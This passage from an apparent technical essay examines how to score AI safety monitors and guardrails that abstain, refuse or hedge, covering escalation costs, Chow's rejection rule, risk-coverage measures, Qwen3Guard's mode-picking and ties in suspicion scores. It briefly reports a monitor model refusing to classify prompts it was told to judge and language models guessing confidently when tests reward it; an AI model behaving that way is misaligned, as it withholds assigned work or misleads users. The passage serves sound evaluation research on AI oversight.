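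### Blocking a case or passing it to a reviewer

If the system blocks messages with missing verdicts instead of escalating them, nobody has to read them, but when verdicts are missing at random it blocks 19,980 harmless messages a day to catch 20 harmful ones. Escalation lets a person or a stronger model release the harmless ones.

Medical triage shows why the difference matters, because blocking a patient is not a safe outcome. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a triage system that records no urgency level if its model is absent, times out or cannot classify the case. Instead, it returns an error with an instruction to triage the patient by hand. An earlier version used keyword matching whenever it had no model, and sent most of the critical cases to the routine queue. The developers removed this fallback because staff do not triage a patient whom the system has already triaged. They describe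 the new design as failing closed, but it escalates the case to staff, which only works if they are there to respond.

To score an escalation, evaluators need to know how well the reviewer decides. If the reviewer stops a share s of the harmful cases without a verdict and a share w of the benign ones, the rates in the notation of the earlier table are

detection rate = (a + s × b) / (a + b + c)

false-positive rate = (d + w × e) / (d + e + f)

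Setting s and w to 1 gives the "alarm" rule, and setting both to 0 gives the "pass" rule. The "alarm" rule assumes the reviewer stops everything, so it overstates both rates for any reviewer who releases some cases.

Suppose the reviewer for the hypothetical monitor stops 80% of the harmful cases and 2% of the benign ones. Reviewing takes time, so the company may have to leave some cases unread.

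| What happens to cases without a verdict | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All go through | 70% | 2.0% |
| The system blocks all of them | 90% | 10.0% |
| The reviewer decides all of them | 86% | 2.2% |
| The reviewer decides a quarter; the rest go through | 74% | 2.0% |
| The reviewer decides a quarter; the system blocks the rest | 89% | 8.0% |

With enough capacity, this reviewer preserves most of the detection gained by blocking and adds almost no false positives. If it can read only a quarter of the cases, the results depend mostly on what the system does with the rest. In the example with 20,000 extra reviews, a team that could handle 5,000 a day would leave 15,000 messages undecided, and the company would again have to choose between letting them through and blocking them. It would help to choose the 5,000 by weighing the effort of a review against the harm from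 each kind of mistake.

A stronger model could read all 20,000, but it may not give a verdict on them either. If it runs behind the same provider's filter, the filter is likely to block many of the same messages. Evaluators should measure the second model's accuracy and coverage on the cases that the first monitor left without a verdict, since its results on the whole test set could be much better than on these cases.

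## The case for giving abstention its own price

A wrong verdict from a monitor can let an attack through, while an abstention may take only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. The rules so far ignore this difference because they either drop abstentions or score them like verdicts. Evaluators can instead give each abstention a stated penalty that is smaller than the penalty for a mistake. A monitor then scores best by abstaining only when its verdict is likely to be wrong.

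The theory behind this approach is called selective prediction, and it goes back to a 1957 paper by Chow on machines that recognize printed characters.

### Selective risk on ten cases

A selective classifier usually has two parts. One produces a label, the other a confidence score, and the system withholds the label if the score is below a threshold. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, describe the standard way to evaluate such a system. It compares coverage with selective risk, which is the average loss on the cases that the system answers. If every error counts the same, this is

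selective risk = wrong verdicts / verdicts given

So selective risk is the error rate under the "exclude" rule, except that evaluators can now move the threshold and see how the rate changes. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage.

Suppose a monitor judges ten cases and gets three wrong. The table lists the cases from most to least confident. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that row's confidence, so that the monitor answers that case and all those above it.

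| Confidence | Verdict | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.92 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.90 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.85 | Right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 0.80 | Right | 70% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33.3% |
| 0.55 | Right | 100% | 3 | 30% |

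A company that can tolerate a risk of 15% could set the threshold at 0.80 and get verdicts on seven of the ten cases. Raising the threshold doesn't always lower the risk. At 0.92 the risk is back up to 25%, because the one confident mistake is now one of only four verdicts.

An evaluation that reports only an "exclude" rate gives one point on the risk-coverage curve. If one monitor has a risk of 14% at 70% coverage and another has 20% at 95%, those figures don't show which is better. With both curves, evaluators can compare the monitors at the same coverage.

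### Chow's rule and the price of a review

The curve shows the available trade-offs, but choosing one requires setting a penalty for abstention. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the usual starting point, in which the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for declining to answer. The value of c can vary from case to case. For example, it would be higher for an agent's transcript than for a one-line request if the transcript took a reviewer longer to check.

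Suppose an error has a penalty of 1, declining has a penalty of c, and the classifier's best guess has probability q of being right. Answering then has an average penalty of 1 − q, so Chow's rule is to decline whenever 1 − q is greater than c. For two labels, let p be the probability that the case is harmful. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the equivalent rule that the classifier should decline when p is between c and 1 − c. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, that range is 0.2 to 0.8. If it is more than half, the classifier should never decline, because the better of two guesses is right at least half of the time.

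This version treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, which they rarely are for a monitor. We can assign penalties of m to a miss, f to a false alarm and r to a review, and assume for now that the reviewer always decides correctly. The monitor has three options.

| Action | Average cost | With m = 100, f = 10, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | p × m | 100p |
| Flag | (1 − p) × f | 10(1 − p) |
| Escalate | r | 2 |

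Escalating is cheaper than passing when r < p × m, which means p > r/m. It is cheaper than flagging when r < (1 − p) × f, which means p < 1 − r/f. The monitor should therefore escalate when

r/m < p < 1 − r/f

With the costs in the table, escalating has the lowest average cost when p is between 0.02 and 0.8. A message with a 5% chance of being harmful costs 5 on average to pass, 9.5 to flag and 2 to escalate. At 90%, flagging costs 1 on average, which is less than the 2 for a review. The range disappears if a review costs more than mf/(m + f), or about 9.1 here. Without a reviewer, the monitor should flag every message with p above f/(m + f), or about 9.1%.

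The message with a 5% chance of harm also shows why confidence in the label is not enough to decide when to abstain. The label "benign" has 95% confidence, so a system that withholds only low-confidence labels would let the message through. Fisch and colleagues make a similar point about lung cancer. For a patient with a 30% risk, "no cancer" is probably the right prediction, but a doctor who knew the risk might plan the patient's care differently.

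Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range of p where escalating is the best choice. The reviewer in the earlier example stopped 80% of the harmful cases and 2% of the benign ones. Escalating then has an expected cost of 2 + 20p + 0.2(1 − p), where the 20p term comes from harmful cases that the reviewer releases. This is the lowest-cost option only when p is between 0.027 and 0.26. Above 0.26, blocking the message has a lower expected cost because the reviewer might let a harmful one through.

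Evaluators can also use these costs to score missing verdicts, by adding m for each miss, f for each false alarm and r for each case without a verdict. The invented monitor from earlier missed 100 harmful cases, flagged 20 benign ones and gave no verdict on 280. If those 280 cases go to a perfect reviewer, the total cost is 10,760, compared with 11,000 for blocking them all and 30,200 for letting them all through. With the fallible reviewer, escalating them brings the total to 14,776, so blocking has the lowest cost.

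If abstaining carries no penalty, a system minimizes its expected penalty by abstaining whenever there is any doubt, so the penalties can't determine a threshold. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) study a system that supports a scientific claim, refutes it or abstains. They assume a larger penalty for wrongly supporting a claim than for wrongly refuting one, and none for abstaining. They try a range of thresholds instead and plot the risk-coverage curve.

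A more serious objection is that Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they can't be known exactly in practice, and proposes limiting how often the classifier may abstain on each class instead. This would suit a company that knows how many reviews it can handle but can't put a figure on the harm from a miss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the rule doesn't need the exact value of p, only whether it is below, inside or above the range. That helps at the upper end of the range, but at the lower end the monitor still has to distinguish a 1% chance of harm from a 3% chance. Evaluators would need many labelled cases to check that it can, because they should expect only two harmful messages among 100 with a true 2% chance of harm.

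Accurate probabilities make it possible to estimate an error rate without labels. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's 1970 result that the error rate follows from how the share of declined cases changes with c, the price of declining. If c falls from 0.20 to 0.19, the newly declined cases are those with a 19% to 20% chance of error, so about a fifth of them would have been errors. Adding up such steps gives the total error rate. A company could in principle estimate a monitor's errors on live traffic this way, but the estimate will be wrong if the probabilities are inaccurate.

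### One number for the whole curve

Researchers comparing many classifiers often want a single number instead of a curve. The most common is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, compute it as the average of the selective risks at each step. For the ten cases above, the average of the last column is 0.164.

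Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this average gives far too much weight to confident errors. If the most confident verdict is wrong and every later one is right, the selective risk is 100% at the first step, 50% at the second and 33% at the third. With ten cases, an error at the top of the list adds 0.293 to the AURC, about 29 times the 0.01 added by an error at the bottom.

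They propose replacing selective risk with "generalized risk", which divides the same errors by all cases:

generalized risk = wrong verdicts given / all cases

Generalized risk measures how often a case entering the system ends in an undetected error. AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage, the share of cases the system accepts. With ten cases ranked by confidence, an error on the most confident case adds 0.10 and an error on the least confident adds 0.01, because an error's weight depends on at how many thresholds the system would accept that case.

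The two measures can rank the two monitors differently. Suppose a second monitor makes only one mistake on the ten cases, but makes it on the case where it is second most confident.

| | Wrong on the 4th, 8th and 9th cases | Wrong on the 2nd case |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate when answering everything | 30% | 10% |
| AURC | 0.164 | 0.193 |
| AUGRC | 0.12 | 0.09 |

AURC favours the monitor with three mistakes, and AUGRC favours the one with a single mistake.

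For a large test, AUGRC also has a simple formula:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

Here acc is the classifier's accuracy when it answers every case, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The first term is the penalty for ranking wrong verdicts above right ones, and the second is the best possible AUGRC at that accuracy. For the ten cases, the formula gives 0.105 and 0.085. These are slightly lower than the values in the table because the formula treats the curve as continuous, but they are in the same order.

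Traub and colleagues found such reversals in real data. They ranked 13 ways of computing confidence on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one method was more accurate than another and better at ranking its errors, yet had a worse AURC. A handful of its 446 errors, on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled, caused this. This is a particular concern for safety benchmarks because people often disagree about what counts as harmful, and a few mislabelled prompts could decide which monitor has the better AURC.

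AUGRC seems a better average than AURC for a monitor that reads all of a company's traffic, because such a monitor has to answer nearly everything and its performance at 10% or 30% coverage hardly matters. An average over only the realistic levels of coverage, which Traub and colleagues also suggest, would be better still. AURC can still be defended for a company that acts only on the surest 30% of verdicts. That company should prefer the monitor with three mistakes, which is right on its three most confident cases. Traub and colleagues also keep selective risk for describing a system at a fixed threshold.

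Forensic scientists had much the same disagreement about how to score inconclusive results from firearms examiners. Excluding those results corresponds to selective risk, and keeping them in the denominator of the error rate corresponds to generalized risk.

### A fixed penalty and the point where caution wins

A simpler method needs no curve. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, score a model by its utility,

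U = ((1 − t)C − tE) / N

where C is the number of correct answers, E the number of errors, N the number of cases and t a threshold between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − t, an error loses t and an abstention earns nothing. If an answer has probability q of being right, giving it earns q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t on average, which simplifies to q − t. Answering therefore pays only when the model is more than t confident.

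Adding t to every score makes t easier to interpret and changes no rankings. A correct answer then scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention t, so t is the partial credit for abstaining. It equals 1 − c in Chow's rule. At t = 0, an abstention scores the same as an error, which is the worst-case rule. With two labels, abstaining can't raise a monitor's expected score unless t exceeds 0.5, because the more likely label is right at least half the time.

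Suppose a bold monitor answers all 1,000 cases and gets 880 right. A cautious one answers only 800 and gets 760 right.

| t | Bold monitor | Cautious monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

The cautious monitor wins when t is above 0.6. In general, the crossover is

t = (C of bold − C of cautious) / (answers from bold − answers from cautious)

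The bold monitor gives 200 more answers than the cautious one and has 120 more correct answers, a ratio of 120 / 200, or 60%. If an answer must be more than 60% likely to be right to be worth giving, the extra answers are not worth having. At t = 0.9, the bold monitor's score is negative, which means it does worse than a program that abstains on everything.

Publishing the crossover addresses the objection that t is arbitrary and that a developer will choose whichever value favours its own monitor, because each buyer can compare the crossover with the level of confidence they need. A harder objection to answer is that a single t penalises a miss and a false alarm equally. A company for which a miss is ten times as bad should use the total cost from the previous part, which requires separate counts for harmful and benign cases.

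### Tests that reward guessing

The penalty may also change how developers build models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that language models state falsehoods confidently partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns a point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still rate an honest "I don't know" below an answer containing errors.

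The incentive to guess is even stronger for a monitor. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 attempts, but a monitor that picks the more likely of "harmful" and "benign" will be right at least half the time.

The OpenAI researchers want existing benchmarks to state the penalty in their instructions, in words such as "Answer only if you are > t confident". A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is therefore 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at t = 0.9. Dividing the utility formula by 1 − t gives the same scores. They argue that an openly stated threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still fair, since every model is given the terms.

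Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested this idea on 4,326 short factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Results from two smaller OpenAI models show that plain accuracy can be misleading.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it answers 60.6 points more of the questions. GPT-5-mini therefore scores higher if t, the minimum acceptable probability that an answer is right, is above 0.076. When the researchers told both models that abstaining would earn nothing, GPT-5-mini guessed too and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the original test therefore came from abstaining more often rather than from a lack of knowledge.

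The researchers also tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, the safeguard prevented many errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, by as much as 13 points for Grok 4. It raised every model's score at every penalty tested when the prompt stated the scoring. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that made the models more reliable.

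Stating the penalty was not enough on its own. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by always answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold in ordinary conversation, which makes such a test less realistic. This objection is weaker for monitors, because the company that deploys one writes its instructions and can state the penalty for a mistake there.

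### Training models to abstain

If a penalty can discourage guessing in a test, developers could also use one in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains a model to state its confidence s along with its answer. The reward is the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between s and correctness. The answer most likely to be right still earns the most on average. An answer with probability q of being right earns an average of q² if the model reports q as its confidence, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, avoids the penalty but earns 0.

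This method aims at calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is a different goal from selecting the right cases to answer. A monitor that is right on 90% of cases and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct verdicts.

On questions that require combining several facts, a model trained instead with a reward derived from AURC was right on 66.0% of the tenth where it was most confident. A model trained with the Brier penalty was right on 53.5%, and one trained only to be correct was right on 45.5%. The model trained only to be correct had an average confidence of 1.00 on a set of right answers and 0.98 on a set of wrong ones, so its confidence was almost useless for choosing which answers to accept. With the AURC reward,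 the averages were 0.89 and 0.52.

Coverage was still low on harder material. Luo and colleagues set a target of 75% accuracy on medical exam questions, where each model got less than 60% right overall. The AURC-trained model reached 78.9%, but it answered only 3.0% of the questions. A monitor with that coverage would send nearly everything to a reviewer. The AURC reward also worsened calibration compared with the Brier penalty. This matters for the three-way rule because its limits of 0.02 and 0.8 are probabilities, so applying them requires calibrated scores as well as a good ranking.

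Terven and colleagues compared two approaches to abstention on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. The first used reinforcement learning to train the model to answer or write "IDK". The second left the model unchanged and decided afterwards whether to release each answer, using either a simple filter based on the model's own estimate that its answer was right or a selector trained to recognize right answers. They scored each method by utility at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

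On 2,000 trivia questions, the filter released answers to 20.2% and was wrong on 23.0% of those. The trained selector released answers to 30.9% and was wrong on 14.5% of those. The changes tried in reinforcement learning gave no consistent benefit. One reason may be that the method rewards each sampled response relative to the others for the same question. If the model attempts an answer every time, the threshold lowers all the rewards equally and doesn't affect what the model learns.

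The selector's utility fell to −0.012 on a second set of 500 questions, which was better than the filter's −0.031 but below the zero that a model would get by never answering. Terven and colleagues had converted the selector's scores to probabilities using questions from the first set, and the conversion didn't work well enough on the second. A company that tunes a monitor's thresholds on a benchmark and then applies them to its own users' messages could have the same problem.

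Terven and colleagues counted an empty or truncated reply as an error when it came from a model that answered directly, but the filters and the selector could reject invalid replies without penalty. This gives the filters and the selector some advantage over the models trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison between the filter and the selector is still fair, because both received the same replies.

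### Refusals have no threshold to move

All of these curves require a confidence score for every case. Specialized guardrails that compute a score for each label can provide one, and a general-purpose model can state its confidence if asked. But a refusal to classify a request comes from the model's training on what to discuss, and a missing bracket in its JSON is a formatting error. Neither is usually caused by a confidence score, so evaluators can't lower a threshold to get verdicts on more of these cases.

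A monitor without a confidence score gives only one pair of coverage and error rate. The language model gpt-oss-20b answered about 75% of the jailbreak and prompt-injection prompts in *BELLS-O*, and those results don't show what its error rate would have been if it had answered 90%. If a competing monitor has a confidence score, evaluators can raise its threshold until it also answers 75% and compare the two at that coverage. This is fairer than comparing their published rates, though it can't show which monitor would be better at higher coverage.

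Confidence scores on the answered cases would solve only part of the problem. The curve would stop at 75% coverage, while AURC and AUGRC are averages up to 100%. To extend the curve, evaluators would have to decide whether refused cases count as errors, which brings back the choice between the older rules. If they calculate the area using only the answered cases, they exclude the refusals again.

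Utility and total cost don't have this limitation, because they can be calculated from counts alone. But a model's refusal is not based on the consequences of a mistake. *BELLS-O* did not offer abstention, so partial credit for refusals would reward the model for ignoring its instructions. Partial credit seems better reserved for monitors whose instructions allowed abstention and stated the penalty for it. For other missing verdicts, the price r can still represent what the company will spend on a review.

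The three-way rule can also help a company decide what to do when a monitor refuses. A refusal has no probability of its own, but evaluators can estimate the share of refusals that occur on harmful cases and use it as p for all of them. For gpt-oss-20b, the earlier estimates of this share were 98% on the test prompts and about 1% or 10% in traffic where harm is rare, depending on how often benign messages trigger refusals. With the costs used above and a perfect reviewer, the system should block the refused cases at 98%, let them through at 1% and send them to a reviewer at 10%.

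## Hedged verdicts and middle labels

A hedged verdict such as "controversial" carries information about the case, but a benchmark that counts only flags and passes has to count it as one or the other.

If the invented monitor had answered "controversial" in all 280 cases where its verdict was missing, it would have labelled 700 harmful cases "unsafe", 200 "controversial" and 100 "safe". For benign cases, it would have labelled 20 "unsafe", 80 "controversial" and 900 "safe". Counting "controversial" as "unsafe" gives the same rates as the "alarm" rule, and counting it as "safe" gives the same rates as the "pass" rule.

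The arithmetic is the same for a hedged verdict as for a missing one, but a company can decide before deployment how to handle a hedge, because the developer has defined the middle label and it ranks between the other two. A refusal or a truncated reply has no such agreed meaning.

### Three labels from two models

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes guardrails from Alibaba's Qwen Team in three sizes (0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters). They label a prompt or a response "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". "Controversial" is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or would be judged differently in different applications.

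The team had few training examples of controversial content, so it used disagreement between models to assign the "controversial" label. It split its training set of more than 1.19 million examples into halves and trained two models on one half, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples so that a strict model tended to label content "unsafe" and a loose one "safe". Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked any example on which they disagreed as "controversial". It repeated the process with the halves swapped, then used a larger model to correct labelling errors.

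The account of the ratios is inconsistent. The team first reports that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, but then says it gave the strict model the extra safe examples. The two descriptions are probably swapped.

A "controversial" label therefore marks content that falls between a strict boundary and a loose one. This differs from a firearms examiner's "inconclusive", which means the evidence is weak, and from an abstention under Chow's rule, which means the chance of error is high. Even when a controversial request is clear, a reviewer can't settle it without knowing the company's policy. Some of these labels probably reflect ordinary difficulty, though, since two models can also disagree because one made a mistake.

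Qwen3Guard has two scoring modes. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The Qwen Team reports the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × detections / (2 × detections + misses + false positives)

The invented monitor has an F1 of 90% in strict mode and 81% in loose mode.

### One mode for every benchmark

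The headline averages for Qwen3Guard use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. The Qwen Team says so under its tables and reports the scores for both modes, so readers can calculate the average for either mode alone.

| Monitor | Prompts, better mode each time | Prompts, strict | Prompts, loose | Responses, better mode each time | Responses, strict | Responses, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
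| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.3 | 85.6 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 88.1 | 84.7 | 84.6 | 82.0 | 81.6 | 81.1 |

These are averages over seven English benchmarks for prompts and seven for responses. The strongest competitor on prompts, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, averages 87.0, followed by WildGuard at 85.8. In the published ranking, all three sizes of Qwen3Guard beat both. When Qwen3Guard uses the same mode on every benchmark, PolyGuard beats all three sizes, and the smallest also falls below WildGuard. The 4B model's position in strict mode is uncertain because the Qwen Team gives two scores for it on one benchmark, 85.6 and 88.4. The higher score would raise its strict average to 86.0, just above WildGuard's.

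For the 8B model, two benchmarks account for the whole difference between 90.0 and 86.2. Loose mode scores 13.9 points higher than strict mode on ToxicChat and 12.5 points higher on OpenAI Moderation, but 15.4 points lower on Aegis.

The choice of mode hardly matters for responses, where every version of Qwen3Guard beats the best competitor, WildGuard (79.9), in either mode. The Qwen Team suggests that benchmark developers disagree more about prompts because some allow borderline requests and trust the model to answer safely, while others want to block the requests themselves.

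The mode matters most in the multilingual prompt test. Strict mode is better in every language listed, so the 8B model's published average of 85.0 comes from strict mode alone. In loose mode, the average over the same 40 languages is about 48.8, compared with 80.9 for PolyGuard. A company that chose loose mode because of its ToxicChat results could get a much worse monitor for its users abroad, unless the company's policy is more permissive than the multilingual test's.

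### What the second mode is worth

The published averages make sense for a company that knows its own policy. If it tolerates borderline requests, it can use loose mode, and the 8B model's loose score of 82.8 on ToxicChat is a better guide to the results it will get than the strict score of 68.9. Someone who knew only that ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation had permissive labels could have got an average of exactly 90.0 by choosing loose mode for those two and strict mode for the rest.

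The earlier guardrail project *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that such gaps come from policy. It introduced a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous content and trained two versions of Llama Guard, a "defensive" one that treats this content as unsafe and a "permissive" one that treats it as safe.

| Test set | Measure | Defensive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | F1 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
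| Aegis | Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| OpenAI Moderation | F1 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.844 | 0.847 |

The two versions have almost the same area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, so they rank content about equally well. They differ in how readily they flag it, so each scores nine points of F1 higher than the other on the test set that suits it.

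The scoring of the Aegis test set helps explain the result. According to *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024), evaluations on it always treat ambiguous samples as unsafe. Of the 1,199 cases, 639 are labeled unsafe and 148 ambiguous. A monitor that flagged every unsafe case and passed all the safe and ambiguous ones would have an F1 of only 89.6%, entirely because the ambiguous cases are counted as unsafe.

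However, using the Qwen Team's comparison as a ranking is unfair to competitors that offer only one setting. The team's ablation (a test with one component removed) shows how much choosing the mode contributes. Before the final correction of the training labels, a 4B model trained without "controversial" averaged 85.8 on the English prompts. With the label, it averaged 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 when the better mode was chosen for each benchmark. The middle label therefore improved the prompt average only when the mode could change between benchmarks.

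In that ablation, the loose mode scored 9.8 points higher than the two-label model on ToxicChat and 10.0 points higher on OpenAI Moderation. If a loose setting helped PolyGuard as much on those two benchmarks, its average would be 89.8, almost level with the 8B model's 90.0. This is only an illustration, since PolyGuard may not have a loose setting that works as well.

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) has a similar imbalance. It reports an "optimal F1" for models that give probabilities, but an ordinary F1 for those that give only a label, such as WildGuard. The Qwen Team's scores for the ShieldGemma models on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation match these optimal values to the last digit. The ShieldGemma models, unlike PolyGuard and WildGuard, therefore seem to have been scored at a favourable threshold on the two benchmarks where Qwen3Guard gained most from choosing its mode.

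### A suspicion score of 50

Some monitors give a number instead of a label. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor to score risk from 0 to 100. The default thresholds are 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one, so a score of 50 is flagged under the strict and moderate policies but passes under the loose one.

A FlexGuard score of 50 means moderate severity, because its scoring guide divides the scale into five bands and 50 falls in the middle of the moderate one. If the instructions instead ask for the probability that a request is harmful, a score of 50 indicates uncertainty. An evaluator who treated every 50 as an abstention would therefore misread FlexGuard.

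Evaluators can avoid choosing a threshold by measuring how well the scores rank the cases. The usual measure is the AUROC, or AUC for short, here the chance that a random harmful case gets a higher score than a random benign one. Equal scores earn half credit, as in the formula given by *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*:

AUC = P(harmful case scores higher) + ½ × P(scores are equal)

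This also works for three ordered labels. For the invented monitor, a harmful case outranks a benign one in 86.6% of pairs and ties with it in 12%, so the AUC is 0.926, counting each tie as half. Merging "controversial" with "unsafe" lowers the AUC to 0.90, and merging it with "safe" lowers it to 0.84, because a binary score discards the distinction between the merged labels.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains why ties get half credit. Its monitors must pick the right account from a set that also contains K wrong ones. A monitor that names only one account leaves all the others tied. If ties counted as losses, a monitor that named one account at random would score 1/(K + 1), or 10% with nine wrong accounts. Half credit keeps the score for guessing at 50%, whether the monitor names one account or scores them all.

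A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how ties are counted. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested whether judges rate the better of two responses higher on a scale from 1 to 5. With ties counted as failures, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters succeeded on 50.1% of pairs and a smaller InternLM model on 16.9%. The paper reports much higher figures when ties are accepted.

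A company can't choose a threshold from a good AUC alone. The AUC can also be misleading if evaluators calculate it for each conversation and average the results, because a monitor might rank the candidates well within every conversation but give much higher scores in some conversations than in others. A deployed monitor usually has one threshold for all conversations, so *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* recommends pooling the scores from all conversations to evaluate the monitor.

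### Round numbers and ties

Language models use few of the values on a scale from 0 to 100, so the scale offers far fewer than 101 useful thresholds. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence. The models used only 15 to 28 different values, and each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. The preference for round numbers probably affects suspicion scores too, though they aren't the same as confidence in an answer.

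When a model's confidence values cluster, a company has fewer thresholds to choose from. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B used eight confidence values across a whole sentiment classification test, and gave more than half of its answers a confidence of exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% required moving to the next available threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

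It also distorts summary measures. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways of computing a model's confidence, scoring each by the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected. One method asked the model four times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. It ranked first when they joined the curve's points with straight lines and last when they used steps.

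They recommend drawing the curve in steps because straight lines can overstate accuracy at the top. Suppose the most confident group contains half of all answers, all tied in confidence, and 80% of them are right. Rejecting some of these at random would leave the expected accuracy at 80%. But by convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system rejects everything, so a straight line to that point credits the method with an improvement that no threshold can achieve.

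Ties also matter when reviewers have time for only the most suspicious cases. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats. The effective number of levels is one divided by the chance that two random answers tie. By this measure, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to only 7 to 10 equally used levels, and a five-point scale to 3 to 4. With an accept-or-reject verdict, answers tied for the top score on 77% to 78% of the prompts, so a selector would have to choose among them at random.

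Some statistics hide ties. Kendall's tau-b, a measure of agreement between two rankings, adjusts for them. With the DeepSeek judge, the accept-or-reject format scored best of the five formats on tau-b but worst on tau-a, which gives ties no credit. Gondara and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the probability of a tie. For a monitor, the number of cases tied at the threshold would be even more useful, because a small change in the threshold can change the verdict on all of them at once.

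Several changes can reduce ties. Every model Dai and Wang tested separated its right answers from its wrong ones better on a 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, though a 0–5 scale was worse than either. Merdjanovska and colleagues weight each possible digit by the probability the model gave it, which produced at least 630 different values per dataset. On the sentiment test, this meant rejecting 28.1% of the answers, instead of 39.7%, to reach 98% accuracy. But the method needs token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

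Another option is to compare cases directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge used about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs, but it nearly always chose one when asked which was better. A company could use such comparisons to order its review queue, but they wouldn't show whether either case was harmful enough to flag.

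### Choosing the mode before the test

The simplest remedy is to report each mode as a separate monitor, as Ding and colleagues do for Qwen3Guard 8B. On their five public prompt benchmarks, it averages 79.7 in strict mode and 84.0 in loose mode, both below BingoGuard's 84.4. Taking the better mode on each benchmark would have raised its average to 85.7 and put it first.

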